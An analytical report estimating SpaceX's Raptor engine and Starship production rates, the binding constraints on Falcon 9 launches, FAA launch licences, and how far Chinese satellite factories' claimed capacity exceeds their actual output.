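SpaceX also seems not to have kept up a rate of one engine a day. In August 2025 observers at McGregor photographed a vacuum Raptor 2 with serial number 580, the highest anyone had seen. Each Starship has only three vacuum engines, so SpaceX can hardly have built 580 of them, and vacuum and sea-level engines must share one sequence. If the numbers continued from Raptor 1, SpaceX had built about 600 Raptors. If they restarted with Raptor 2, the total was nearer 750, since Raptor 1 numbers had reached at least the 150s. An undated company blog, Basenor's *Inside SpaceX's Starship Factory*, gives "more than 600", which weakly supports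 the lower total. SpaceX had built nearly 400 engines by around the start of 2023, so either total means it then built only about 80 to 150 a year, less than half the rate of one a day.

SpaceX had little use for more Raptors. The twelve Starship test flights between April 2023 and May 2026 needed at most 468 engines, or about 150 a year, and fewer once SpaceX began to refly boosters. Building hundreds of Raptor 2s for storage would have been wasteful with Raptor 3 on the way.

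| Period | Version | Evidence | Engines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Raptor 1 | Musk's statement | 180 (run rate) |
| July 2021 to about early 2023 | Raptor 1 and 2 | 100 built, then nearly 400 | 170–210 |
| 2022 | Raptor 2 | NASA official's statement | 365 (run rate) |
| About early 2023 to August 2025 | Mostly Raptor 2 | serial numbers | 80–150 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Raptor 3 | serial numbers | about 150 |

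### Raptor 3 in 2025 and 2026

SpaceX appears not to have published a current production rate for Raptor 3. The best evidence is the engine numbers seen at McGregor. Alcantarilla Romera reported number 24 there in early August 2025, and observers saw number 98 in early February 2026. That is 74 engines in six months, or about 150 a year. Newer engines may still have been at the factory at the time of either sighting, and vacuum engines may be numbered separately, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower.

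SpaceX showed the first Raptor 3 in August 2024, so it took about a year to reach number 24 and only another six months to reach 98. This looks like the early part of a production increase, and output may well have risen since February. But SpaceX still lists "scaling production of Starship vehicles and Raptor engines" among the steps needed to reach its planned launch rate. The filing also places Raptor production at Hawthorne and describes McGregor as a test site, so it isn't clear how much the second factory contributes.

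A baseline of 150 Raptors a year is more defensible than the widely repeated figure of one a day. On these figures, unit output hasn't grown since 2021, so it has no doubling time. But Raptor 3 has almost twice the thrust of Raptor 1 and costs a quarter as much, according to an announcement that ORAC (2026) copied to a pilots' forum. The total thrust of the engines built each year has therefore risen by roughly 60% in four and a half years, which implies a doubling time of six or seven years.

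### Why engines are slow to build

A rocket engine has few moving parts, but they work under extreme conditions. Its turbopump uses a turbine to drive pumps that force fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber at very high pressure. Raptor's chamber has reached about 330 times normal air pressure, according to Wccftech. The turbopump spins very fast, with hot gas at one end and liquid oxygen at around −180 °C at the other, and a small flaw in a blade or seal can destroy the engine. Merlin burns a little of its propellant separately to drive the turbine and discards the exhaust. In Raptor, all of the propellant passes through the turbines before reaching the chamber. This wastes less propellant, but it requires two turbopumps and more parts that can survive hot, high-pressure gas.

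The chamber would melt without cooling, so fuel flows through many narrow channels inside its wall before it burns. Machinists must cut or print those channels precisely and seal them, because a blocked one can let the flame burn through the wall. Workers then join the large components and add tubing and sensors. Boucher (2014), in *SpaceX Reaches Milestone With 100th Merlin 1D Engine*, lists the large components as the injector, turbopump, gas generator, thrust chamber, valves and actuators.

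SpaceX designed Raptor 3 to reduce this work. The company prints metal parts in layers, so it can merge many pieces into one and run pipes and cooling channels inside the metal. The engine needs no heat shield or fire suppression system, and Tesla Oracle's *Raptor 3 Starship engine is lighter, less complicated yet more powerful* (2024) expected the simpler design to speed up production. This is reasonable because fewer parts mean fewer joints to weld and fewer leaks to find. But a fault inside a large printed part is harder to reach and may mean scrapping the whole piece. Printing also moves some of the work from people to machines, so output depends on how many printers the company has. Raptor 3 serial numbers don't yet show faster production than Raptor 2 achieved in 2022.

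### Test firing as a limit

SpaceX also fires every engine in an acceptance test to confirm that it works before putting it on a rocket. In 2014 a Merlin went from California to Texas to be fired alone, then back to California to be installed on a Falcon 9. It then returned to Texas to be fired with the other eight booster engines, before a final test at the launch site.

SpaceX uses the 15 test stands at McGregor for new engines, used engines and development work. NASASpaceflight counted 20 engine tests there in one week of September 2025, eight of Raptors and 12 of Merlins. The Merlin tests were about two and a half times the number of new Merlins SpaceX needed each week. The eight Raptor tests would barely have been enough to accept one engine a day even without development tests, and some were clearly for development. One Raptor 3 test that week ended in an explosion after 40 seconds,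 and SpaceX did not use the stand again that week. A larger explosion and fire occurred during a Raptor test at McGregor in 2026, shortly before the first Raptor 3 flight, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX Starship V3 Engine Goes Up in Flames at Texas Site*.

Test stands may not have limited Raptor production in 2025, since the factory was making only about three engines a week. In 2021, according to Teslarati, SpaceX was already building two extra stands so that it could accept an average of one engine a day. Higher production would still need more test capacity. Robots in the factory wouldn't shorten a firing, but a full-length burn takes only about six minutes, so most of a stand's time goes on mounting, preparing and inspecting the engine and repairing the stand. Better automation could shorten those steps.

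### Two slower engines

Engine output can be low when the customer wants few engines, as with the RS-25. NASA uses four of these hydrogen engines on each Space Launch System rocket, which flies once. In 2015 it gave Aerojet Rocketdyne a $1.16 billion contract to restart production, with a goal of four engines a year, according to Interesting Engineering's *SpaceX is building one next gen Raptor engine every day*. Raptor 2 has about the same thrust, and even at the lower rate of 150 a year, SpaceX builds almost 40 times as many Raptors. But four engines a year are enough for one rocket a year, which is about what NASA planned, so the RS-25 rate is weak evidence of how fast a company could make such engines.

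Blue Origin's BE-4, which burns methane like Raptor, is a better comparison. Blue Origin opened an engine factory in Huntsville, Alabama, in 2020 and planned to build about 42 engines a year. Seven BE-4s power the booster of its New Glenn rocket, and two power United Launch Alliance's Vulcan. New Glenn flew twice in 2025 and Vulcan once, so launches used 16 engines that year. Production was probably higher, because Blue Origin was also building engines for later flights, but the launches don't show that it had reached 42. So even a well-funded Western maker of large engines, other than SpaceX, was probably producing dozens a year.

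### From engines to Starships

A complete Starship has 39 Raptors, 33 on the booster and six on the upper stage. One engine a day would equip about nine new vehicles a year, with no allowance for spares or rejects. The estimated 150 a year would equip fewer than four, and Musk's goal of two to four a day would equip between 19 and 37. The number of engines per vehicle has grown since 2021, when SpaceX planned 35, with 29 on the booster. The booster's count had risen to 33 by the time of a Musk progress update covered by Payload, a space industry news site. The same engine output now equips about a tenth fewer vehicles.

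As with Falcon 9, reuse matters more than the production rate. If SpaceX reflies boosters many times but loses every upper stage, each flight uses up little more than six engines, so 150 new engines a year would be enough for about 25 flights. At that rate, SpaceX's goal of 10,000 launches a year would take about 60,000 engines a year, or 160 a day. If both stages could fly 100 times, the same goal would take about 3,900 new engines a year, or 11 a day.

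## Finding what limits launches: upper stages and Starship vehicles

Besides engines, a Falcon 9 launch needs a finished upper stage, a booster, a free pad, a clear range (the sea and airspace that must be empty during a launch), a ship for the booster to land on, and satellites to carry. If one of these runs short, it limits the number of launches, and engineers call it the binding constraint. A forecaster has to identify it because making more of anything else adds no launches.

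### The procedure

Launches per year equal the smallest of several numbers:

launches = min(U, B × f, P × s, R × r, S)

U is the number of upper stages the factory can finish in a year. B is the number of boosters, and f is the number of flights each can make in a year. P is the number of pads, and s is the number of launches each pad and its range can handle. R is the number of recovery ships, and r is the number of landings each can take. S is the number of full payloads ready to fly.

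Suppose a company could build 100 upper stages, fly its boosters 150 times, launch 120 times from its pads and land 135 boosters at sea, but had only 90 payloads. It would launch 90 times. Ten more payloads would raise that to 100, and then upper stages would be the limit. A new pad would not add launches in either case.

The formula needs capacities, and the usual mistake is to fill in the quantities the company used instead. Falcon 9 uses one upper stage per launch, so the number used equals the number of launches whether stages are scarce or plentiful. Companies seldom publish capacities, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as finished parts piling up while waiting for something else, or a pad that is never idle.

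### Falcon 9 in 2025

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, so it needed a new upper stage every 2.2 days but only eight new boosters all year. The capacities below are rough estimates, and each depends on the assumption beside it.

| Input | Launches a year it could support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Upper stages | at least 165 | SpaceX used this many |
| Booster flights | 240 | 20 boosters, each flying once a month |
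| Pads | 230 | three pads, each as busy as the busiest one |
| Recovery ships | 155, plus boosters that land on shore | three ships, each taking one landing a week |
| Payloads | 185 | 70 Starlinks a week, 26 per flight, plus 45 other missions |

Boosters had the most spare capacity. Teslarati put the fleet at 10 to 20 boosters some years ago. With a fleet of 20, each booster would have flown once every 44 days in 2025, though a booster can fly again within a month.

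The launch pads probably had spare capacity too. The busiest, SLC-40 in Florida, hosted 38 launches in the first half of 2025, about one every five days, according to NASASpaceflight. In the second quarter SpaceX set a new record for the shortest gap between two launches there, right after a gap that nearly matched the old record. If the pad had been the limit, SpaceX would have worked near the record pace all the time. But the other pads have different jobs (one also launches astronauts), so 230 launches a year is optimistic.

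Whether recovery ships limit launches is less clear, because a difference of a few days per trip would decide it. If a ship needs a week to sail out, receive a booster and bring it home, three ships can recover about 155 boosters a year.

### Were upper stages the limit?

Upper stages may limit launches because they are the one large part of the Falcon 9 that SpaceX has to build for every flight. Ars Technica's *To reuse or not reuse* (2026) recounts that Musk once wanted to reuse the whole rocket, but chose instead to recover the fairings and make the upper stage cheaper to build. An upper stage needs a heat shield and spare propellant to survive the return from orbit, and every kilogram of those takes the place of a kilogram of payload.

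Upper-stage output therefore had to rise as fast as launches. When SpaceX was launching every 2.7 days, *SpaceX is superb at reusing boosters, but how about building upper stages?* called the Hawthorne factory's pace "blistering" and suggested that Starship's full reuse could end any worries about production bottlenecks.

This shows that upper stages could have limited launches, but it doesn't directly show that they did. A shortage of stages would have delayed launches whose boosters and satellites were ready, and SpaceX doesn't appear to have reported any such delays. It also doesn't publish how many finished stages it has in stock.

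With ten more upper stages in January 2025, SpaceX would have needed 260 more Starlink satellites to launch on them, and its Redmond factory was still making at most 70 a week. SpaceX launched about as many satellites that year as it made. So satellites were probably at least as scarce as upper stages in early 2025.

In 2026 the limit on launches was almost certainly demand. SpaceX was launching at a pace of about 150 rockets a year, although it had already shown it could build 165 upper stages a year. The company was saving its next satellites for Starship. WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026) reports that SpaceX had already announced its last Falcon 9 Starlink mission from Florida.

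I think upper stages, satellites and perhaps recovery ships were all near their limits in 2025, as one should expect at a well-run company, which has no reason to pay for capacity it can't use. Relieving only one constraint therefore gains little. On the rough figures above, unlimited upper stages would have allowed perhaps 10% more launches before something else ran out. A projection that doubles launches has to double nearly everything in the table, except where reuse or idle time provides slack.

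### How many Starships SpaceX has built

SpaceX doesn't appear to publish a yearly count of finished Starships either. The number of flights gives a minimum for upper stages built (SpaceX calls them ships), because SpaceX had never recovered one until November 2026, so every flight before then used a new one. The minimum is slightly lower for boosters, because SpaceX had caught three and flown two of them again, all from versions before the current V3 (*SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026).

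| Period | Full test flights | New ships flown | New boosters flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–2024 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Serial numbers give a maximum for how many Starship vehicles SpaceX has built. The first full flight, in April 2023, used Ship 24 and Booster 7. Flight 15, in November 2026, used Ship 42 and Booster 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). The numbers advanced by 18 for ships and 15 for boosters in just under 3.6 years, or about five ships and four boosters a year. In the three years or so before the first flight, ship numbers advanced by about eight a year, but those ships were prototypes, many of which SpaceX scrapped or abandoned.

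The flights and the serial numbers give similar rates, so four to five complete vehicles a year is a fairly safe baseline. The rate hasn't grown, so it has no doubling time. It also fits the estimate of about 150 Raptors a year, which is enough for just under four vehicles.

We can't tell from the match whether engines held back vehicles or vehicles held back engines, and perhaps neither did. SpaceX flew no Starship between October 2025 and the first V3 flight on 22 May 2026 (Wall 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). It spent those months introducing a new ship, booster, engine and pad. A company still changing its design has little use for a stock of old vehicles, so the present rate reflects the pace of testing more than the factory's capacity.

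### Starfactory, the Gigabays and the targets

SpaceX has built far more factory space than four or five vehicles a year require. Starfactory, its plant at Starbase in South Texas, covers about a million square feet (93,000 square metres), twice the size of the main Falcon 9 factory, according to *SpaceX has built the machine to build the machine*. The plant makes nose cones, fins and other sections. Crews stack the sections upright in tall halls, and SpaceX is adding larger halls, called Gigabays, in Texas and Florida.

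The stated targets are much larger than the output.

| Target | Ships a year | Multiple of five a year | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's figure for settling Mars | 100 or more | 20 | 4.3 |
| SpaceX's long-term goal for Starfactory | 365 | 73 | 6.2 |
| Texas expansion | about 1,000 | 200 | 7.6 |
| Musk's highest figure | up to 10,000 | 2,000 | 11 |

During the fourth test flight, in June 2024, a SpaceX manager said the company's goal was to build one ship a day, as *SpaceX wants to build 1 Starship megarocket a day with new Starfactory* reported. The last two figures are less reliable because they come from Particle News, which summarises other outlets' stories. The expansion it describes, at about $250 million and 65,000 square metres, is probably the Texas Gigabay.

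SpaceX expected to open the next part of Starfactory in the summer of 2024, but since then it has flown about as many ships a year as before. Floor space is therefore a poor guide to output, at least while a design is changing. Even the lowest target, a hundred ships a year, would require other factories to grow too. The ships alone would need 600 Raptors a year, four times as many as SpaceX seems to build.

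*SpaceX is superb at reusing boosters* argues from SpaceX's record with Falcon upper stages that 100 ships a year is possible, and this is the best argument for that rate. The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because a Falcon upper stage has one engine and no heat shield, while a Starship has six engines and thousands of heat-shield tiles and has to survive the return from orbit in good enough shape to fly again.

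### Starship's flights in 2026

Starship released working Starlink V3 satellites for the first time on Flight 13, on 24 July 2026 (Boyle 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). The flight was suborbital, so it added no satellites to the network.

Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit, where it deployed 26 V3 satellites. One of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb, and the other five burned longer to make up for it. According to the company's account, which David (2026) reprinted in *SpaceX Report*, controllers checked that the three engines they needed later were healthy before sending the ship on to orbit. They cut the mission from ten hours to three and brought the ship down in the Pacific.

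Flight 15 launched on 13 November with another 26 satellites. The ship circled the Earth 14 times, and the launch tower's arms caught it about 22 and a half hours after lift-off. The booster, which SpaceX had also hoped to catch, ended its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm and was lost over the Gulf, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. As of 1 December, neither SpaceX nor the US aviation regulator had published a date for Flight 16, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026).

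By then Starship had put 52 satellites into orbit on two flights. SpaceX's design figure for V3 is 100 tonnes per flight with both stages reused, and neither flight came near it. A newspaper column, La Prensa's *Para despegar* (2026), put the Flight 14 load at 52 tonnes, or two tonnes for each of its 26 satellites. That is a little above the estimated limit of 1.7 tonnes per satellite, which would give a load of about 44 tonnes. Both loads are about half the design figure, so anyone using 100 tonnes should also run the numbers at 50.

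### If every ship flies once

If SpaceX recovers its boosters but loses every ship, it can launch only as many times a year as it builds ships. Five ships a year would carry 500 tonnes at 100 tonnes each, or 250 tonnes at 50 tonnes each. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the 2,213 tonnes that SpaceX launched on Falcon in 2025. Matching that total would take about 22 ships a year carrying 100 tonnes each, and building one such ship a day would allow 36,500 tonnes a year.

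In this case launches can grow only as fast as the factory's ship output, because the Texas site could handle several times more launches than the factory can supply ships for. SpaceX isn't quite in this position yet, since it hasn't recovered a V3 booster. If it lost both stages every time, the limit would be the four boosters it builds a year.

### If each ship flies many times

If each ship flies n times, building five ships a year allows 5n launches a year, or 100 when n = 20. Raising n from 1 to 2 increases launches as much as doubling ship production.

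The multiplication leaves out the delay caused by turnaround, the time between one flight of a ship and its next. If SpaceX delivers five ships evenly over a year and each flies monthly, an average of only 2.5 ships are in service that year, and they fly about 30 times. Launches reach 100 a year only after the fleet has grown to about eight ships.

The other catch is that designs go out of date. Let V be the ships built per year, T the number of years before SpaceX replaces the design, and d the days between flights. Then

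launches = V × min(n, 365 × T / d).

If a ship could make 50 flights but needed 30 days between them, and SpaceX replaced its design after two years, it would fly only 24 times before being retired. Building five such ships a year would then support 120 launches a year instead of 250. Halving the turnaround to 15 days would raise that to about 240.

Musk thinks Ship 42, which the tower caught, could fly again within weeks once crews have inspected and refurbished it, according to Soha's *Viral khoảnh khắc tỷ phú Elon Musk hóa 'Iron Man đời thực'* (2026), a Vietnamese report. That is an early estimate for a single vehicle. The only record to compare it with is Falcon's, where flights per booster rose slowly. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015, and by March 2026 had reflown one 34 times.

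Propellant supply becomes a problem at high launch rates. A fuelled Starship weighs about 5,300 tonnes, nearly all of it liquid oxygen and methane. If a road tanker carries 20 tonnes, one launch takes about 250 loads. A hundred launches a year would need about 70 tankers a day, which is heavy traffic but possible. At 450 launches a year it would be more than 300 a day, so SpaceX would need pipelines and on-site plants to make liquid oxygen from air.

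### Pads and licences

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, still allows up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published on 14 October, confirms this limit and opens a review of a much higher one. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) describes how the limit has changed.

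| FAA review of the Texas site | Launches a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, as later re-evaluated | 5 | replaced |
| 2025 | 25 | in force |
| Proposed, phase 1 | 100 | under review |
| Proposed, phase 2 | 456 | under review |

The FAA is taking comments until 7 December 2026. It must then publish a draft, hear more comments and finish the study before it can change the licence, so the limit of 25 will probably stand well into 2027. The only alternative it is studying is to leave things as they are. Local residents have sued SpaceX over the effects of launches, but Clubic's *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk* predicts approval because the federal government wants the space industry to grow. The FAA also proposed five changes to its licensing rules in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA reviews plan for up to 456 Starbase launches a year*.

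SpaceX has flown Starship at most five times in a year, so the licence hasn't limited its launches. With reuse, five new ships a year would be enough to exceed the Texas limit if each made more than five flights.

Launch pads in Florida would allow more launches. Early in 2026, the FAA finished its environmental study of 44 Starship launches a year from pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center, but by 1 December it had not announced a Starship licence there. SpaceX also wants up to 76 launches a year from SLC-37 at Cape Canaveral, as Bower reported in *Proposal*. The FAA is preparing a supplementary study for that site because its 2025 review left out airspace closures and rocket trajectories. If SpaceX got everything it has asked for in both states, it could launch 576 times a year.

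The next table combines ships and permissions, at 100 tonnes per launch and with enough boosters.

| Ships built a year | Flights per ship | Launches the ships allow | Launches permitted | Launches | Tonnes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 500 | ships |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | both |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | licence |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | both |
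| 365 | 1 | 365 | 576 | 365 | 36,500 | ships |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 576 | 500 | 50,000 | ships |

Under the present Texas limit, Starship would carry about 2,500 tonnes a year with full loads, slightly more than Falcon 9 launched in 2025. As the last two rows show, building five ships a year and flying each 100 times would carry more than building one a day and flying each once. Flying each ship 100 times would need very fast turnaround, though. Flying 500 times a year takes about 41 ships if each flies monthly, or about ten if each flies weekly.

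Even with a licence, SpaceX needs pads that can support the launch rate. Phase 2 would allow launches only from Monday to Friday, so 456 a year would mean about 1.75 every weekday from the two Texas pads. Each pad would handle about 230 launches a year, three times the 2025 rate at SLC-40, the busiest Falcon pad. SpaceX also wants to land both stages at the site, which would mean up to 912 landings a year.

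Musk wants SpaceX to pass its goal of 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*. SpaceX has two pads in Texas, is preparing three in Florida and plans 12 (ten, according to Clubic) in Louisiana, where it expects to start launching in 2029. Launching 10,000 times a year from 17 pads would require an average of 1.6 launches a day from each pad, with no days off for weather or repairs.

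## Testing Chinese claims of satellite factory capacity

China builds more satellites than any country except the United States, but few of its producers publish how many they finish. Most published figures are nameplate capacities announced by companies and city governments. One survey added these up to 4,050 satellites a year, while China launched 371 in 2025. A forecast that treated the capacity total as current output would start almost three and a half doublings too high.

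### Guowang and Qianfan

Most of the planned demand comes from two state-backed broadband networks. Guowang ("national network") belongs to China Satellite Network Group, or SatNet, which the central government set up in 2021. It is due to have 12,992 satellites. Qianfan ("Thousand Sails") belongs to SpaceSail, which the Shanghai government backs. It is due to have about 15,000, with 1,296 in the first phase.

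Both must meet deadlines to keep their radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates spectrum, requires an operator to launch 10% of a constellation within two years of a start date, half within five years and all of it within seven, according to CircleID's *Guowang Finally Launches Ten Large Production Satellites*. Guowang's first deadline, for 1,300 satellites, falls at the end of 2029, as Sabah's *Uydular yörüngeye fırlatıldı* (2026), a Turkish report, notes. The rule would then put the second at the end of 2032 and the last at the end of 2034. (Sabah gives 2035 for the halfway point, which doesn't fit the rule.)

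| Year | Guowang satellites launched | Qianfan satellites launched |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 54 |
| 2025 | 126 | 54 |
| 2026, to November | about 113 | 110–270 |
| Total | about 250 | 220–380 |

The Guowang column leaves out test satellites. SatNet had 222 production satellites in orbit on 9 October 2026, according to Mediasat's *China launches 27th batch of GuoWang internet satellites* (2026), and it launched three more groups, probably of nine each, by 20 November. Jonathan's Space Pages listed 288 satellites launched and 283 in orbit at the end of November, so nearly 40 of the 288 were probably test satellites.

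The Russian technology site iXBT reported that the 20 November rocket carried 30 satellites, apparently mistaking the 30th group for a group of 30. Thirty satellites of the usual type would weigh about 21 tonnes, three times what that rocket can lift to a 700 km orbit.

Qianfan's total is much less certain. Deng (2026), in *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation*, reported that the launch on 3 November carried the 21st group for polar orbits. If SpaceSail launched its groups in order, with 18 satellites in each, it had launched 378. But it had launched only about 200 by June, so reaching 378 would have required launching a group every two weeks since then. The low end of the range is the June count plus the 18 satellites launched in November.

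SatNet planned to launch 310 satellites in 2026, 900 in 2027 and 3,600 a year from 2028. By 20 November it had launched about a third of the 2026 total, and its pace was the same as in 2025. To meet its 2029 deadline, it would need to launch about 340 a year from now on, nearly three times its present rate. The later deadlines would require about 1,700 a year from 2030 to 2032 and 3,200 a year in 2033 and 2034.

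### How heavy the satellites are

According to Mediasat, SatNet's Guowang satellites come in two designs, one of about 695 kg and one of up to 1,000 kg. A current Starlink weighs 575 kg, so the Guowang satellites are about 20% to 75% heavier. CircleID's early estimate of over 2,000 kg assumed that the rocket carried its maximum payload, and was probably at least double the true mass. CircleID's estimate of about 320 kg for a Qianfan satellite is also weak, because it is based on four AI chatbots' guesses of how much the rocket could lift. If that estimate is roughly right, a Qianfan satellite weighs a little over half as much as a Starlink.

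At these masses, Guowang and Qianfan together launched 105 to 145 tonnes in 2025, or 6% to 8% of Starlink's tonnage that year. Their share by number of satellites is almost the same, because the heavy Guowang satellites and the light Qianfan ones together average about the same mass as Starlink's.

### The factories and their claims

Genesat, which builds many of the Qianfan satellites, has a plant in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai. According to Xinmin Weekly (2024), SpaceSail and a partner founded the company in 2022, the first satellite left the line in December 2023, and Genesat expected to make 300 a year. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin (2025) described 12 main workstations and reported that the plant would reach 300 a year, at one satellite every day and a half, once production had fully ramped up.

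Those two numbers don't agree, since a satellite every day and a half is only 243 a year. The figures for the company's second plant don't agree either. Advanced Television's *China's Thousand Sails satellite plan at Phase 2* (2025) gave its capacity as 150 satellites of about a tonne plus 300 smaller ones a year, with one finished per day. That is 450 satellites a year, but one a day is only 365. The figures may describe alternatives or different shift patterns, but nobody could have measured them on a working line.

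For the other plants, the capacity claims come from SpaceNews reports on the state groups' production lines when they were new, from SpaceNews's later *China ramps up satellite production capacity amid constellation ambitions*, and from the Nantong government's *How NETDA produces 100-150 satellites annually* (2026). The evidence of output comes mainly from *In 2025, China Launched Nearly 400 Satellites....but Who Built Them?* (2026) by Curcio, who runs a consultancy on the Chinese space industry.

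| Plant | Owner | Status | Claimed per year | Evidence of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songjiang, Shanghai | Genesat | first satellite December 2023 | 300 | one batch in 2025, probably 18 |
| Songjiang, second plant | Genesat | contract signed March 2025 | 450 | none yet |
| Wenchang, Hainan | regional project | under construction in April 2026 | about 1,000 | none yet |
| Taizhou, Zhejiang | Geely (carmaker) | operating | usually quoted as 500 | under 150 in 2025 |
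| Tianjin | CAST (state) | operating | over 200 | part of a joint 201 in 2025 |
| Wuhan | CASIC (state) | operating | 240 small ones | not among the main builders of 2025 |
| Nantong, Jiangsu | GalaxySpace | operating | 100–150 | a few large satellites |
| Jilin province | mainly Changguang | operating | 400 | 27 in 2024, 22 in 2025 |

The China Academy of Space Technology (CAST), the country's main state satellite builder, and the Shanghai Engineering Center for Microsatellites, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, together built the 201 satellites, about twice as many as in 2024. Subtracting those 201 and Changguang's 22 from the 371 satellites China launched leaves at most 148 for Geely, and several other companies share that remainder.

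### The utilisation ratio, step by step

The test needs only public figures.

1. Add up the nameplate capacity of the plants in operation. Leave out those still under construction.
2. Count the satellites launched in the same year, from a catalogue that outsiders keep.
3. Divide the second number by the first.
4. Correct for plants that opened partway through the year and for finished satellites still on the ground.
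5. Look for the cause of whatever gap remains.

Hello Space, a Chinese trade outlet, found 55 satellite factories. Of these, 36 were operating, with a combined capacity of 4,050 satellites a year, and 19 were under construction or planned, which would add 3,310. SpaceNews, which reported the survey in April 2026, described the total as a theoretical maximum. The 371 satellites launched, a figure from Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, equal 9% of the operating factories' capacity (371/4,050).

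That comparison is a little unfair to the factories, because the capacity figure is for early 2026 and the launches are from 2025. If a quarter of the capacity opened too late to add to 2025 output, and makers also had 200 finished satellites in storage at the end of the year, the ratio would be 571/3,040, or 19%. For the Redmond factory, the ratio is about 85%, based on some 3,100 Starlinks launched and a capacity of 3,640.

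The ratio has probably risen slightly in 2026. If launches outside the two networks stay near their 2025 level of about 180, China will have launched 400 to 600 satellites that year, or 10% to 15% of the same capacity.

The total also combines satellites of very different masses. GalaxySpace's Nantong plant can handle satellites from 100 kg to two tonnes, and a line that makes 150 light ones a year will make fewer heavy ones. Converting the total to tonnes therefore requires knowing the satellite mass assumed for each plant.

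### Why the gap is so large

The usual explanation is a shortage of rockets, and the launch figures support it. China had made 71 launches in 2026 by 9 October, a pace of about 92 a year. A rocket usually carries nine small Guowang satellites or 18 Qianfans, so launching 4,050 satellites would take 450 flights at nine each, or 225 at 18. Even at only 300 kg each, 4,050 satellites would weigh about 1,200 tonnes, three times what everyone except SpaceX launched in 2025.

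There is also direct evidence of a rocket shortage. Curcio's *Update on the China Satcom Market* (2026) reports that SpaceSail asked for bids to launch its satellites several times in 2025 and cancelled because too few companies bid. SatNet had taken nearly all the suitable rockets. Gong Shengping, a professor at Beihang University, described the core problem as satellites waiting for rockets, according to *竞逐天穹 商业航天发力下半场* (杨 and 王, 2025), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper. But the article also lists insufficient satellite manufacturing capacity among the industry's problems, which is odd if the factories could already make ten times what China launches.

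Slow ordering mattered at least as much before 2025. SatNet launched only 16 satellites, all tests, between its founding and late 2024. Curcio blames its first managers, who came from state defence companies and were used to having contracts before they spent money. The government replaced them in early 2025, mostly with people from telecoms and state administration, and SatNet then launched 16 groups of satellites in a year. SpaceSail was short of money. It raised about $1 billion in early 2024 but did not close its next round until the last week of 2025. In December 2024 it aimed to have about 600 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025, according to NewSpace Index's *Genesat (Qianfan, G60, Thousand Sails)*, but it reached 108.

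Changguang had largely finished its Earth-observation constellation by 2024, so it needed fewer satellites and used about 6% of its province's claimed capacity. This low use had little to do with rockets.

Design changes probably explain less. Faulty thrusters kept about 15 of the first 54 Qianfan satellites from climbing properly, and Genesat reworked its design over its first two launches. Both would slow a new production line, but SpaceSail launched again in January and March 2025, so the faults didn't stop production for long.

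Some of the claims are also too high. XunTianqianhe, a small Shanghai maker, could build about ten satellites a year before it moved to a new site. It then gave its capacity as 50 and said it wanted to reach 100 to 300 within two years, according to Taibo (2025). Makers have announced such capacities for several years, but output has not matched them. Baughman, in *China's Satellite Super Factories and U.S. National Security*, a paper from the US Air Force's China institute, expected three private factories to be able to make over 1,000 satellites a year "by early next year". China's makers then launched 371 satellites in total in 2025.

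It is hard to say how much of the gap each cause explains, because no Chinese plant has yet run anywhere near the rates that the largest claims imply. The highest demonstrated output is the 201 satellites that two state builders made at several sites.

### Rockets, engines and recovery

Launch pads, like factories, have run well below their claimed capacity. China Daily (2025) reported that analysts at Minsheng Securities put the capacity of the first two commercial pads at Wenchang, on Hainan island, at 32 launches a year. *Wenchang Commercial Launch Site Plans to Complete New Facilities in 2026* (China in Space) counts eight launches in a little over the site's first twelve months. The operator planned to add two more pads in 2026. One of the existing pads needs about four weeks between launches, which allows about 13 launches a year, so reaching 32 from two pads would require faster turnaround.

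Most of China's newer rockets burn kerosene in YF-100-family engines, which state companies build. The Long March 12, one of the two main rockets for the small Guowang satellites, has four YF-100Ks on its first stage, with a combined thrust of about 5,000 kilonewtons. It had flown nine times by October 2026, using 36 of these engines. One flight a month would take about 50 engines a year. SatNet's plan to launch 3,600 satellites a year would take 400 Long March 12 flights and 1,600 first-stage engines, about ten times the number of Raptors SpaceX seems to build in a year.

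The private company LandSpace makes the methane-burning TQ-12 engine. Nine of the TQ-12A version power the first stage of its Zhuque-3 rocket. LandSpace doesn't seem to publish how many engines its plant can make in a year. It was seeking 7.5 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from a share sale and planned to spend 2.77 billion of it on production for reusable rockets, according to *Blue Arrow Aerospace sprints to the Science and Technology Innovation Board* (Lei, 2026; Blue Arrow is another name for LandSpace). Much of its manufacturing capacity was therefore still to come.

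Reusing boosters would reduce the number of engines needed, as it did for Merlin. A hundred Zhuque-3 flights a year would use 900 first-stage engines if LandSpace threw every booster away, but only 45 if each booster flew 20 times, as the company intends.

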